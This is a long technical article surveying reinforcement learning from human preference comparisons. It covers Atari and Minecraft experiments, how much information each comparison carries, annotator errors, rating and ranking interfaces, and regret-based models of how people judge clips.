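Demonstrations greatly improved play in the three added games and in Q*bert. In Q*bert, an agent with demonstrations and about 1,100 comparisons played better than one with 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations. Even a fifth of the recordings, typically a single run, made a significant difference. Across the games, demonstrations usually halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play.

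The comparisons also helped, and about 1,000 of them were enough for the combined method to beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. In Pong, the tester lost by 8 points on average, but the agent learned to win by 19. The main exception was Private Eye, where adding comparisons to the demonstrations made the agent much worse unless the program also made the extra labels.

A poor demonstration can hold an agent back. The tester was not very good at Enduro, and agents played it better without the recordings. In Breakout, the best tactic is to tunnel through the bricks and bounce the ball around behind the wall. The tester never did this, and the extra labels, which always favoured the tester, lowered the agent's score.

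### The learned reward against the real score

Ibarz and colleagues also compared their agents with agents that used the same basic algorithm and demonstrations but trained on the real score. The learned-reward agents had the full 6,800 synthetic labels and the extra labels from demonstrations. The last column shows the tester's average score.

| Game | Learned reward | Real score | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
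| Beamrider | 4,100 | 5,170 | 16,204 |
| Breakout | 85 | 310 | 38 |
| Enduro | 1,200 | 1,930 | 641 |
| Hero | 35,000 | 106,000 | 71,023 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 3,000 | 4,640 | 33,220 |
| Pong | 19 | 11 | −8 |
| Private Eye | 52,000 | 42,500 | 72,415 |
| Q*bert | 14,000 | 21,800 | 89,210 |
| Seaquest | 500 | 12,400 | 74,374 |

Agents trained on the learned reward did better than agents trained on the game score in Pong and Private Eye and worse in the other seven games. The largest gap is in Seaquest, where the agent scored low because it didn't surface. The comparisons also didn't show how many more points the game awards for rescuing a full load of divers than for shooting enemies.

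Ibarz and colleagues warn that this comparison is unequal. The labels came from a program that consulted the score, so the agent had indirect access to the score and its annotator never made a mistake. But the 6,800 pairs of 25-step clips cover at most 340,000 steps, or 0.7 percent of the 50 million steps in training, while the rival agents received the true reward at every step. The researchers add that an agent shown the score on only 1 percent of its steps would do very badly, though they give no figures.

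A studio would use human annotators, so its results could be worse than those in the table. When people replaced the program in the 2018 experiments, the agents did better in Beamrider, about the same in most games, and clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong.

The learning algorithm also made a large difference. Ibarz and colleagues compared their agents without demonstrations, which used a version of DQN, with the A3C agents of 2017, all trained on synthetic labels. DQN scored higher in Enduro (1,600 to 0) and Breakout (100 to 20), while A3C scored higher in Beamrider (10,000 to 3,000) and Q*bert (13,000 to 5,800). More labels did not reliably help, as DQN scored higher in both Beamrider and Q*bert with 3,400 labels than with 6,800. A low score may therefore reflect how the agent learns, even when the comparisons and the learned reward are good.

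Enduro also shows that a reward network can predict choices poorly and still train an agent well. Points in this game depend on speed, so two nearly identical clips often differ by a point, and the synthetic annotator preferred the higher-scoring one. The network couldn't reproduce these distinctions, and its prediction error was more than four times the lowest possible value. But it learned to recognise important events such as crashes, which was enough for the agent to drive well.

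### Games in 2025 and 2026

Much recent work on comparisons uses simulated robots and synthetic labels, as Assmus and colleagues did in their main tests of SP3O. Three other studies from 2025 and 2026 include games, two using human judgements and one using an AI model as the annotator.

In *OPRIDE*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) recruited 15 people with gaming experience to compare clips from five Atari games. Each person made 50 comparisons per game, for a total of 750 per game. The agents learned from a fixed set of recorded play and did not play while learning.

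To get more from so few answers, the method keeps more than one estimate of how much reward will follow from each situation, and asks about the pairs of clips whose ranking changes most from one estimate to another. Suppose one estimate values clip 1 at 10 and clip 2 at 4, while another values them at 5 and 9. The estimates rank the clips differently, so an answer would be useful. If the second estimate gave them 5 and −1 instead, both values would be lower but the difference between the clips would be the same, and the program would look for another pair. Yang and colleagues tested this method on seven robot-arm tasks. In all seven, it gave better results than choosing pairs by disagreement about the rewards within the clips, as the 2017 algorithm did.

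The method also makes the agent more short-sighted where the estimates are unreliable. For the 30 percent of situations with the most disagreement, it lowers the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.7. If the lower factor applied for ten steps in a row, a reward at the end would count for about 3 percent of its value instead of 90 percent. Mistaken predictions about the distant future therefore affect the agent's actions less.

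This approach beat four other methods of learning from comparisons in all five games. It scored 257 in Breakout, compared with 154 for the next-best method. The scores were 13,535 and 8,294 in Q*bert, and 17.8 and 15.3 in Pong. These results suggest that a few hundred human answers can be enough for an agent to learn useful play from recordings. They don't show how much worse the agents played because they learned without the score, since Yang and colleagues did not include an agent trained on it. The scores are also hard to compare with those from 2017 and 2018, when agents had to produce their own experience.

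*Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) started from ratings instead of choices between clips. The ratings came from an earlier study in which 50 people watched an agent learn and continuously rated its behaviour, for five minutes in a bowling game and ten minutes each in a treasure hunt and a game of hide and seek. People's standards shifted as the agent improved, so similar behaviour could get a high rating early on and a low one later.

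Ji and Chen therefore compared only ratings given close together. They took ten consecutive ratings, spanning about five seconds, and formed all 45 possible pairs. The behaviour with the higher rating counted as better, and a difference of less than 5 percent of the rating scale counted as a tie. They then trained a separate reward network for each person. In the most successful version, all 50 networks voted on each pair, and Ji and Chen used the share of votes as the label for training a final reward.

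After the people left, agents trained for another 15 minutes in bowling and 50 minutes in the other two games. In all three games, the voting version beat the earlier method, which predicted the ratings directly. In the treasure hunt and hide and seek, it also beat agents trained with a reward written by experts, which was based on distances and on how much of the area the agent had explored. The method was less reliable when each person's network was used alone. In the treasure hunt, that version did slightly worse than the earlier method when all 50 people were included.

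This is good evidence that human judgements can outperform a particular hand-written reward. It is weaker evidence that comparing clips can replace the score, because nobody compared clips, and the agents also received the game's own reward for success while people were rating them.

*VLM-AR3L* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaced all human judgements with those of Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model that can interpret images. Given a goal in words, the model chose which of two still images came closer to it. The model had no access to a score, so its choices are not synthetic labels in the sense used so far. They were correct for 76 to 82 percent of test pairs in four tasks from the building and survival game Minecraft.

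Two reward networks learned from the answers. The first rates the current image. The second compares it with the image from 16 steps earlier and gives a reward of 1 for clear progress, −1 for a clear setback and 0 otherwise. The second network helps when no single image is better than the rest. If the task is to keep moving clockwise around a ring, for instance, every position is equally good and only the direction of movement matters.

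Chen and colleagues compared the resulting agents with agents trained on one of two hand-written rewards. One reward gave points for steps such as getting closer to an animal or landing a blow, and the other gave points only for success. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Minecraft task | AI comparisons | Written reward with steps | Written reward for success only |
|---|---|---|---|
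| Fight a spider | 85% | 99% | 84% |
| Milk a cow | 95% | 38% | 37% |
| Shear a sheep | 70% | 67% | 47% |
| Hunt a cow | 52% | 58% | 15% |

The figures are averages over three training runs, each tested at its best point with only five attempts. The standard error for the stepwise reward was 25 percentage points in shearing and 33 in hunting, so the differences between that reward and the AI comparisons in those two tasks are weak evidence that either is better. The stepwise reward was better for fighting the spider. The comparisons were far better for milking, but in that task, adding points for approaching the cow barely improved on rewarding success alone, which suggests that the formula was poor. The tasks were also short, since the agent started with the right tool in hand and the animal nearby.

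## How much does one comparison tell the learner?

Several of the agents described above learned from very little instruction, only a few thousand choices between clips. Each choice conveys at most one bit, which is the information in the answer to a question with two equally likely answers. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) proposes asking people for ratings instead, partly because a binary comparison conveys "only a single bit".

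Mistakes reduce the figure. If both answers are equally likely beforehand and the annotator picks the wrong clip with probability *e*, an answer conveys on average

1 + *e* log₂ *e* + (1 − *e*) log₂(1 − *e*) bits

This comes to about 0.71 bit at an error rate of 5 percent and 0.53 bit at 10 percent, the range of error rates Ibarz and colleagues observed. They assumed that an annotator makes 750 comparisons an hour, about one every five seconds. An hour's work therefore conveys roughly 400 to 535 bits, consistent with their estimate of "a few hundred bits per hour". All 6,800 comparisons in their fullest schedule would convey at most 4,900 bits, about as much as 600 characters of plain text.

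Even these figures are upper limits, because an answer conveys less when the reward network could have predicted it. If the network correctly gives clip 1 a 90 percent chance of being preferred, the answer from an annotator who never makes mistakes conveys only 0.47 bit on average.

A written reward gives the agent a number at every step, so a run of 50 million steps provides 50 million numbers. In many games most of these are zero, so the count exaggerates how much more information a written reward provides than comparisons do. Comparisons can be competitive with a written reward because they only have to convey the goal. The agent learns from its own play how the game works and how to reach that goal.

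### What the choices leave undetermined

Some properties of the reward stay unknown however many comparisons an annotator makes. For example, adding the same constant to every step's reward changes no comparison between clips of equal length, so the comparisons can't be used to determine that constant. The constant matters when the agent influences how long a run lasts.

Suppose one policy finishes a maze in 100 steps with a total reward of 20, and another wanders for 500 steps and earns 10. Adding 0.1 to the reward at every step raises the totals to 30 and 60, which makes wandering the better policy but doesn't change the result of any comparison between 25-step clips. Christiano and colleagues set the average reward to zero, which determines the constant but gives no evidence that zero is the right average. Comparing clips of different lengths could in principle reveal the constant, but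 only if annotators add up the extra moments the way the formula assumes.

The size of a reward is also hard to learn. Ibarz and colleagues point out that a choice between rewards of 10 and 11 produces the same label as a choice between 10 and 100. The network can learn the difference only if it happens to receive other pairs that relate the sizes of these rewards. For example, a clip with five 10-point events should beat a clip with one 11-point event and lose to a clip with one 100-point event. Together, these answers show that five 10-point events are worth more than the 11-point event but less than the 100-point event. But a clip of under two seconds may be too short to contain five such events.

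Disagreement among human evaluators can supply some of the missing information. Assmus and colleagues use the share of evaluators who prefer a clip to estimate the difference in reward between two clips. The estimate is rough. With 50 evaluators and a true difference of 1, its standard error is about 0.3, and halving that would take 200 evaluators. If all 50 agree, the formula gives an infinite difference, whether the true difference is large or enormous. Synthetic labels that always favour the higher score contain no such disagreement.

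Ibarz and colleagues attribute part of the low score in Seaquest to the fact that a comparison doesn't show how much better one clip is than the other. In Seaquest, rescuing a full load of divers earns far more than shooting enemies. An annotator who sees one clip of each will choose the rescue, but would make the same choice if the rescue were worth only slightly more. A rescue takes time that the agent could spend shooting, so if the reward network underestimates the rescue's value, the agent can earn more predicted reward by shooting.

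Exact reward sizes are not always necessary. In the 2017 experiments, Christiano and colleagues followed a common practice for Atari and clipped every game reward to between −1 and 1, so agents trained on the score received the same reward for an event worth 10 points as for one worth 1,000.

### Ties

An answer conveys at most one bit when the annotator must choose one of the two clips. If the annotator can also answer "equal" and all three answers are equally likely, each answer, including a tie, can convey up to 1.58 bits.

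The learner gets much less information from a tie when most answers are ties. If 90 percent of pairs are ties and the rest split evenly, the average falls to 0.57 bit per comparison, and with 99 percent ties it falls to 0.09 bit. Ibarz and colleagues found a high proportion of ties in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where points are rare. A tie also doesn't show whether both clips were good or both were bad.

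Longer clips reduce the number of ties. Suppose one step in 100, at random, earns points. Two single steps will both earn nothing 98 percent of the time, but two 25-step clips will do so only about 61 percent of the time. Christiano and colleagues report that using clips kept ties from making up a large majority of their data, and that ties remain useful as long as they are not too common.

### How long should a clip be?

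Christiano and colleagues compared learning from clips with learning from single frames on simulated robots, using 700 synthetic labels and five runs for each task. Agents that learned from clips did much better, and those that learned from single frames would have needed significantly more comparisons to match them. The researchers did not run this test on Atari, where their reward network needs four consecutive frames as input.

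Longer clips helped the learner more per clip but less per frame, as the limit on information from each comparison would suggest. A clip twice as long is more likely to show something important, but the comparison still produces only one answer, which the learner must divide among twice as many steps.

The annotator's time matters too. People needed a while to understand the situation in even a very short clip, so a single frame was not much quicker to judge than a short clip. Beyond a certain length, judging time grew roughly in proportion to clip length. Christiano and colleagues tried to choose the shortest clips for which this was true, and settled on one to two seconds. On Atari, longer clips were often easier to compare because they gave more context.

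*Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that single frames from video games can be easier to collect than full videos and give a richer training signal, but it is comparing them with rankings of whole trajectories. Its argument is compatible with using clips of a second or two, which spread each answer over far fewer steps than a whole game does and still show movement.

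### Choices against numerical scores

A precise score for each clip would contain more information than a choice between two clips, including how much better one is. Christiano and colleagues tested whether the extra information helps by training the reward network to predict each clip's true total reward.

A score gives the learner more information than a choice does, but that does not guarantee a better agent. On the simulated robots, predicting choices worked much better than predicting scores. The researchers think this is probably because rewards varied greatly in scale, which made exact scores hard to predict. On Atari, where they had limited the rewards to between −1 and 1, neither method was consistently better across games.

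These scores came from a program and were always correct. People would probably give worse scores, since Christiano and colleagues found that people give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, especially for the robots and for new behaviours such as backflips. This was their main reason for using comparisons.

### Wrong answers

To measure the effect of mistakes, Ibarz and colleagues corrupted different shares of their synthetic labels. Error rates like those of their human annotators had little effect in most games but did significant harm in Montezuma's Revenge, possibly because so few pairs in this game are informative. If 2 percent of 6,800 pairs show a real difference, there are 136 useful answers. If annotators also made mistakes on pairs that should be ties, an error rate of 5 percent would produce 340 wrong answers, and false preferences would outnumber true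 ones.

Wrong answers may harm learning more in simulated robot tasks than in most Atari games. In the B-Pref experiments of 2021, an error rate of only 10 percent led to poor performance. B-Pref also introduced other faults for simulated annotators, and *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) applies all five faults at once. The simulated annotator in that paper gives more weight to the end of a clip, chooses with some randomness, skips pairs in which neither clip earns much, calls close pairs equal, and has some of its answers flipped at random.

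Annotators probably don't make mistakes equally often on all pairs. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) tested errors that depend on what the clips show. In one version, the annotator made more mistakes when two clips were alike. In another, the annotator made mistakes on the pairs for which the reward network predicted nearly equal total rewards. A third combined the two.

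The experiments used three simulated robots and a method called RIME, which removes or reverses labels that conflict strongly with the network's predictions. The table shows the average total reward for a running robot at four error rates.

| Where the errors fall | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 652 | 555 | 473 | 309 |
| On similar clips | 585 | 568 | 381 | 270 |
| Where the network is undecided | 550 | 455 | 182 | 2 |
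| On a mix of the last two | 562 | 508 | 295 | 0 |

Each figure comes from five runs whose results varied widely, so only the large gaps are convincing. For this robot, errors were most harmful on pairs where the network's prediction was uncertain. A correct answer is most informative on these pairs, and a wrong one does not conflict with the network's predictions strongly enough for RIME to detect it. Across all three robots, errors that depended on the clips did more damage than random errors in 83 percent of cases at the 10 percent error rate. RIME often did worse than methods with no special protection against errors.

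Labeling errors can be fairly harmless when the two clips are similar. If the clips are nearly identical, a wrong label raises and lowers the reward for almost the same images, so most of the change cancels out. With 40 percent of labels wrong, a walking robot scored 360 when the errors were on similar clips, compared with 120 when they were random. In a pole-balancing task, an AI annotator mislabeled 46 percent of pairs, mostly ones with similar images, and the agent still learned.

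No human took part in these tests, and a human annotator cannot see the network's predictions. The worst results in the table are therefore realistic only if the pairs that are hard for the network are also hard for people.

Correct answers can cause similar trouble if the reward network is too simple to fit them. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) report an example from the racing game Gran Turismo 7 in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*. They used 1,429 comparisons, each favouring the faster of two laps, to set a single number, the weight on progress along the track. Some pairs did not fit any positive weight, and under the usual cross-entropy loss they cancelled the effect of the others, so the weight stopped at 0.5.

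The researchers replaced this loss with one based on

1 − *y* tanh(α(*R*₁ − *R*₂))

where *y* is 1 if clip 1 is better and −1 if clip 2 is better, and α sets how quickly the curve flattens. A pair has most influence when the predicted sums are close, and almost none when the network confidently predicts the wrong clip. With this loss the weight rose to 7, and the agent's average lap time was 271 seconds, compared with 278 for the usual loss and 276 for the game's default reward. Muslimani and colleagues also prove that, as α grows without limit, errors do not change the best reward as long as each pair is more likely to get a right answer than a wrong one.

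However, a correct answer also has little influence when it contradicts a confident but mistaken network. The new loss had a smaller advantage with human judgements. In a moon-landing game with 148 human comparisons, agents landed on the target in 70 percent of attempts with the new loss and 50 percent with the usual one, a difference that was not statistically significant. The usual loss also lacked the 2017 allowance for random answers, which limits the influence of surprising labels in much the same way as the new loss.

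Some choices that look like errors may be disagreements with the official reward. Yang and colleagues, who train agents on reward-free recordings, found that people's choices between clips of a robot hand manipulating a pen contradicted the official reward 55 percent of the time in one dataset and 60 percent in another. They treat these choices as noise, and show in a separate simulation that every method they tested gets worse as the error rate approaches 50 percent, the rate at which a choice conveys nothing about the reward. But random answers would also be wrong half the time, so a rate of 60 percent suggests that some annotators were judging something other than the official reward.

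### Asking for more than a choice

Letting annotators give more detailed answers can raise the maximum amount of information the learner gets from each one. The figures below assume that every possible answer is equally likely and that annotators make no mistakes.

| Answer | Clips watched | Most bits per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Better or worse | 2 | 1 |
| Better, worse or equal | 2 | 1.58 |
| Preference on a five-step scale | 2 | 2.32 |
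| Rating on a four-step scale | 1 | 2 |
| Ranking of four clips | 4 | 4.58 |

A graded preference, from "strongly prefer A" to "strongly prefer B", also gives some information about how much better one clip is than the other. Kharyal and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Wilde and others in which graded preferences outperformed simple choices.

Kharyal and colleagues' method uses human ratings of clips, such as "bad", "neutral" and "good". It takes one clip from each class, ranks the clips by the total reward the network predicts, and trains the network to bring that ranking closer to the human one. If people rated three clips 1, 2 and 0 but the network ranks them 0, 2 and 1, the squared errors are 1, 0 and 1, and the loss is their average, 0.67. The method needs no fixed boundaries between classes, so an annotator can add or merge classes during training.

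This method was compared with one earlier rating method and three comparison methods on six simulated robot tasks. It learned faster than those methods in three tasks and reached a higher final reward in four tasks. Each method received the same number of answers, although an annotator has to watch two clips to make a comparison and only one to give a rating. However, the simulated ratings came directly from the true reward, so they were free of the inconsistency that led Christiano and colleagues to prefer comparisons.

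Eight people then rated recorded clips, giving 100 ratings per task. They used between 4 and 12 classes, and some put only one clip in a class. The agents learned nearly as well from these ratings as from simulated ones. Participants rated their workload at about 2 on a scale from 1 to 7. This is good evidence that people can give usable ratings. But the study compared the new method only with the earlier rating method, so it does not show that human ratings work better than human comparisons.

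Converting ratings into comparisons can also produce many pairs without adding information. Muslimani and colleagues converted the ratings from this study and obtained an average of 9,900 pairs per person for one task. Those pairs contain no more information than the roughly 100 ratings each person gave, which is at most about 360 bits with 12 rating classes.

*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), which uses an AI model as the annotator, fits rankings with the Plackett-Luce model, an extension of Bradley-Terry to more than two options. Plackett-Luce treats a ranking as a series of choices, first the best clip, then the best of those left, and so on. If the network predicts sums of 2, 1 and 0 for three clips, the chance of picking them in that order is 0.665 × 0.731, or 0.49. Ranking four clips could convey more than twice as much information per clip as comparing them in pairs, but the annotator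 has to keep all four in mind.

An annotator can also explain a choice. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) collected 350 human comparisons of a simulated off-road robot, with reasons such as "safe clearance" and "shorter path". One network learned to predict both the choice and the reasons, and the robot trained on a mixture of the learned reward and a hand-written one. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) also adds reasons to comparisons.

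In Nayak and colleagues' experiment, adding reasons raised the share of runs that reached the goal safely from 67 to 73 percent when the learned reward had a low weight, and from 65 to 68 percent when it had a higher one. Three judges who did not know which policy they were watching liked the results much more. But the researchers got success rates of 75 and 82 percent without reasons, by penalising large rewards and sudden changes in reward between steps, and the judges liked those policies at least as much. The reasons may therefore have helped mainly by keeping the network from fitting 350 choices too closely, which a simple penalty can do without extra work for the annotator.

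Another approach is to show many behaviours at once. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes an interface that arranges clips on a circular chart, with similar ones close together. The user selects two groups and says which is better, and the program turns the answer into several pairs. If the groups contain five and eight clips, it makes eight pairs, enough to include every clip. When the researchers used every possible pair instead, which would be 40 in this example, agents often got stuck with mediocre behaviour.

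Ten people with experience in reinforcement learning spent 21 minutes with the group interface and 21 minutes with the ordinary one, teaching a one-legged robot to hop forward. The group interface produced 86.7 percent more preferences, and 10.8 percent of them were wrong, compared with 12.8 percent for the ordinary one. Pairs made from one judgement are not independent; if they were, the group interface would have provided about twice as much information. Robots trained with the group interface earned an average reward of 1,043, compared with 648 for the ordinary one, but with so few participants the difference was not statistically significant. Participants found the group interface more mentally demanding.

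In simulations on six tasks, Kompatscher and colleagues gave each method the same number of preferences. Comparing groups suggested by the program worked worse than comparing single pairs. Comparing groups picked by a simulated user worked slightly better than single pairs, but the difference was not significant. The simulated user also picked the groups by looking at the true rewards, which a person could not do.

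## What is a person judging when choosing between two clips?

A viewer whose choice contradicts the official reward may have made a mistake, or may be answering a different question from the one the algorithm assumes. The standard method assumes that people compare partial returns, which are the sums of the rewards within each clip. It therefore doesn't account for the situations in which a clip starts and ends. Two short clips from an unfinished chess game contain no reward, but someone who knows chess will usually prefer one of them.

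### Reward collected or decisions made

The researchers behind *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* proposed in 2022 that people judge a clip by its regret, meaning how far its actions fall short of the best available. The formula uses the value of a situation, *V*, which is the total reward the best policy would collect from there onwards. If nothing in the game depends on chance, then

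regret = *V*(start) − (*R* + *V*(end))

where *R* is the clip's partial return. Regret is therefore what the agent could have expected at the start, minus what it has collected and can still expect at the end. Both accounts put their quantity into the Bradley-Terry formula to get the probability that a person chooses clip 1:

partial return: *P* = 1 / (1 + exp(*R*₂ − *R*₁))

regret: *P* = 1 / (1 + exp(regret₁ − regret₂))

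Suppose each step gives a reward of -1 and the goal is five steps away. In one clip, the agent moves two steps closer to the goal, and in the other, it moves two steps farther away.

| | Two steps nearer | Two steps away |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −2 | −2 |
| Value at the start | −5 | −5 |
| Value at the end | −3 | −7 |
| Regret | −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 | −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4 |

The partial returns are equal, so the first formula gives each clip a 0.5 probability of being chosen. The second formula gives a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻⁴), or about 0.98, that the person chooses the clip that moves nearer.

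The two accounts can also lead to opposite choices. In another example from the 2022 paper, one car speeds towards a brick wall and the clip ends just before the crash, while a second car avoids a crash but gets scraped. The first car has the higher partial return because the scrape slightly reduces the second car's reward, while the first car's crash falls outside the clip. The second car has the lower regret because it did as well as it could in a bad situation.

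The general formula for regret, which also covers games with chance, adds up *V*(*s*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*) over the steps, where *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action *a* in situation *s* and plays as well as possible afterwards. Buying a lottery ticket is a mistake by this measure even if the ticket wins. The change in expected return, *R* + *V*(end) − *V*(start), would count the win because it depends on what actually happened. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) distinguish the two measures in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback).

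For example, a van is ten steps from its goal and enters a tunnel that comes out either 4 or 20 steps from the goal, with equal probability. Entering doesn't count as a step. The average distance after the tunnel is 12 steps, so entering was a mistake with a regret of 2, wherever the van comes out. The change in expected return is +6 if the van comes out 4 steps away and −10 if it comes out 20 steps away. Without chance, the change in expected return is regret with the sign reversed, so an experiment on a game without chance can't show whether people judge by regret or by the change in expected return.

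### Fifty people and a delivery van

The 2022 study tested the two formulas on a game of this kind. It recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. They watched a van cross a ten-by-ten grid to a destination. Reaching the destination added 50 to the score and hitting a sheep subtracted 50. Either event ended the run. Each move subtracted 1 on ordinary road and 2 on brick, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. Participants learned these amounts as sums of money and drove the van themselves before comparing 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After excluding people who had misunderstood the task or seemed inattentive, the researchers had 1,812 choices from 50 people.

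A formula that gives every pair even odds has a cross-entropy loss of 0.69. The partial return formula had a loss of 0.62, and the regret formula had a loss of 0.57. As a geometric average, partial return gave people's actual answers a probability of about 54 percent, and regret gave them about 57 percent. Regret was the better predictor, but neither formula predicted individual answers well. Ties explain some of this, since neither formula can have a loss below 0.69 on a tie.

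A more direct test compared pairs of clips with the same difference in partial return. People still tended to favour the clip that did more to improve the van's situation (rank correlations were at least 0.3), a tendency that partial return alone can't explain.

The researchers also divided the choices into smaller sets and learned a reward from each. With sets of about 18 to 90 choices, the regret formula led to a nearly optimal policy more often. With about 180 or more, both formulas always led to one, though the regret formula's policy had the higher average score in almost every set. So a wrong assumption about people did little harm in this game once there were a few hundred choices. However, the researchers had collected a second batch of pairs solely to improve the partial-return formula's results, and without that batch it did worse than a van moving at random.

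These participants knew the rewards and had played the game. The researchers acknowledge that a viewer who can't tell a good move from a bad one can't judge by regret. Even the participants weren't perfect judges, because the researchers had deliberately made the best route hard to work out from most positions.

Regret also takes a lot of computation, because the program must find the best policy for every reward it tries during training. In the delivery game, the researchers used an approximation and a reward with only six adjustable weights, but the loss was still unstable. Contrastive preference learning, described earlier, avoids the problem by fitting the policy directly.

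### Whether the answers identify the goal

The 2022 paper also proves that if people judge by regret and give unlimited answers, any reward that fits all their answers has the same best policies as the true reward. A clip that contains only best actions has zero regret, and every other clip has more. The top-ranked clips therefore show which actions are best in each situation, and any reward that produces the same ranking must make the same actions best.

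Answers based on partial return aren't guaranteed to reveal which action is better. Suppose an agent can take a safe action worth 0, or a gamble that wins or loses with equal probability, where a loss is worth -10. If a win is worth 11, the gamble averages 0.5 and is better than the safe action. If a win is worth 9, the gamble averages -0.5 and is worse. A viewer who judges by partial return and never makes mistakes ranks the clips the same way in both cases, with the win first, the safe action second and the loss last, so the answers can't show whether the agent should gamble.

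If a win is worth 11, a viewer who judges by regret prefers both gambling clips to the safe one, even the clip in which the agent loses. This settles the question, but judging this way is hard for someone who has just watched the agent lose 10 points. Random variation in partial-return answers can also help settle it, as explained above.

The researchers found two other gaps. One is the undetermined constant discussed above. The other is that partial-return answers about single-step clips contain no information about the discount factor, whereas regret already accounts for the future.

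### When the viewer is wrong about the game

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, agree that people look ahead but object that the regret formula assumes they do so correctly. In their example, a robot should reach a treasure on the right side of a grid as quickly as possible. One viewer wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left reappears on the right, and so prefers a clip in which it moves left. A program that interprets this choice using the real rules, as if the viewer knew them, will infer that there is something valuable on the left.

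One proposal is that a person judges a clip by its bootstrapped return, *R* + *V*(end), where *R* is the reward within the clip and *V*(end) is the reward the person expects after it ends, whether or not that expectation is correct. The program estimates the reward and these expectations as two separate functions. In chess, for example, a viewer may often prefer clips in which the opponent loses a queen. The program should attribute this preference to a belief that capturing the queen helps to win, and give reward only for winning.

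Marklund and Van Roy prove that the separation works if a reward function can express what the person wants in the long run, and if the person prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following it. If people actually judge by partial return, the method still recovers a suitable reward, because the program can set the beliefs about the future to zero. The method also recovered the reward in simulations with mistaken viewers, but this is weaker evidence than the 2022 paper's test on real choices.

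SP3O, described above, relies on a similar assumption. Assmus and colleagues argue that people who watch an agent's clips can learn how it is likely to continue.

### Mistaking regret for reward

Methods that assume people don't look ahead have succeeded, which needs explaining if people do look ahead. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens when people judge by regret but the program assumes they judge by partial return. Both formulas add up one number per step and compare the totals, so training runs as usual. However, the number the program learns for each step estimates the action's advantage, which is its regret with the sign reversed, instead of its reward.

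In the example with the goal five steps away, a step nearer has an advantage of 0 and a step away has an advantage of −2. An agent that treats these numbers as rewards will walk straight to the goal. In general, the best action in every situation has an advantage of 0 and every other action has a negative advantage, so an agent that maximises the total takes the best action every time, whatever the discount factor. It may also learn faster, because it finds out immediately whether each step was good. In tests on 100 small grid games, agents learned faster from estimated advantages than from the true reward.

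The difficulty again comes from the constant that comparisons can't determine. If every number comes out 1.5 too high, a step nearer earns 1.5 and a step away loses 0.5. Stepping back and forth then earns 1 per round trip, so in a game that ends at the goal, an agent does better by never arriving. If the numbers come out too low, the agent will try to end the run early, even in a game where it should continue.

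Knox and colleagues tested this in 1,080 training runs on small grid games, using synthetic labels based on regret. They compared agents that treated the learned numbers as rewards with agents that took the action with the highest number. In 1,005 runs, the two performed equally well. In 73 of the other 75, which method did better depended, as predicted, on whether the agent could gain by going round in a loop.

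Extending clips past the end of a run with zero-reward steps can remove some of the risk by bringing the best action's number closer to 0. Hiding the ends of games from the agent, as in the 2017 and 2018 Atari experiments, also helps, because the agent can no longer choose between finishing and continuing. Knox and colleagues conclude that assuming partial return is less harmful than it looks, which may explain why the method works as well as it does. They still consider it simpler to take the action with the highest number and skip the reinforcement learning.

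### Changing how people answer

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make people's answers fit the formula. They taught participants the delivery game and its rewards, then steered one group towards judging clips by partial return and another towards judging them by regret, and compared both with a control group. The table shows whether the answers moved closer to the intended formula.

| What the researchers changed | People per group | Towards partial return | Towards regret |
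|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the quantity for each clip | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught people to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught it in one game, then used another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Reworded the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | Not significantly |

In the first experiment, the interface displayed each clip's partial return or regret, but nobody told participants to use it. A studio couldn't copy this, because calculating either number requires the reward that the comparisons are meant to reveal. Teaching people is more practical. In the third experiment, participants learned to calculate partial return or regret in the delivery game, then compared clips of a spaceship travelling to Earth. Those who learned about regret reported more trouble concentrating, and the researchers suspect that the calculation tired them.

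The control group's answers in the spaceship experiment are further evidence of how people judge by default. The regret formula fitted them better than the partial-return formula fitted the answers of people taught partial return. The group taught regret therefore had less room to improve.

Rewording the question is the easiest change to make. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?" The group steered towards partial return saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and the group steered towards regret saw "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Only the question about immediate outcomes had a statistically significant effect, and that effect was small.

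The researchers then added tunnels with random exits, so that regret and the change in expected return would differ. They asked one group "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping to draw attention to where the van ended up. Instead, the question moved answers significantly closer to regret, while the shift towards the change in expected return was not significant.

When people's answers followed a formula more closely, a program using the same formula usually learned a better reward. The exception was the group that learned to calculate partial return. Their answers followed the formula well but led to worse policies than the control group's answers did. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to gaps in what can be learned from partial-return answers. The evidence about policies is weaker than the evidence about answers, because most groups had only nine or ten people and the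 policies were judged from graphs without a statistical test.

They also suggest deliberately collecting judgements of both outcomes and decisions, because the two together contain more information than either does alone. Someone judging outcomes would say that winning a lottery is better than losing, but when judging the decision, the same person would say that buying the ticket was a mistake.

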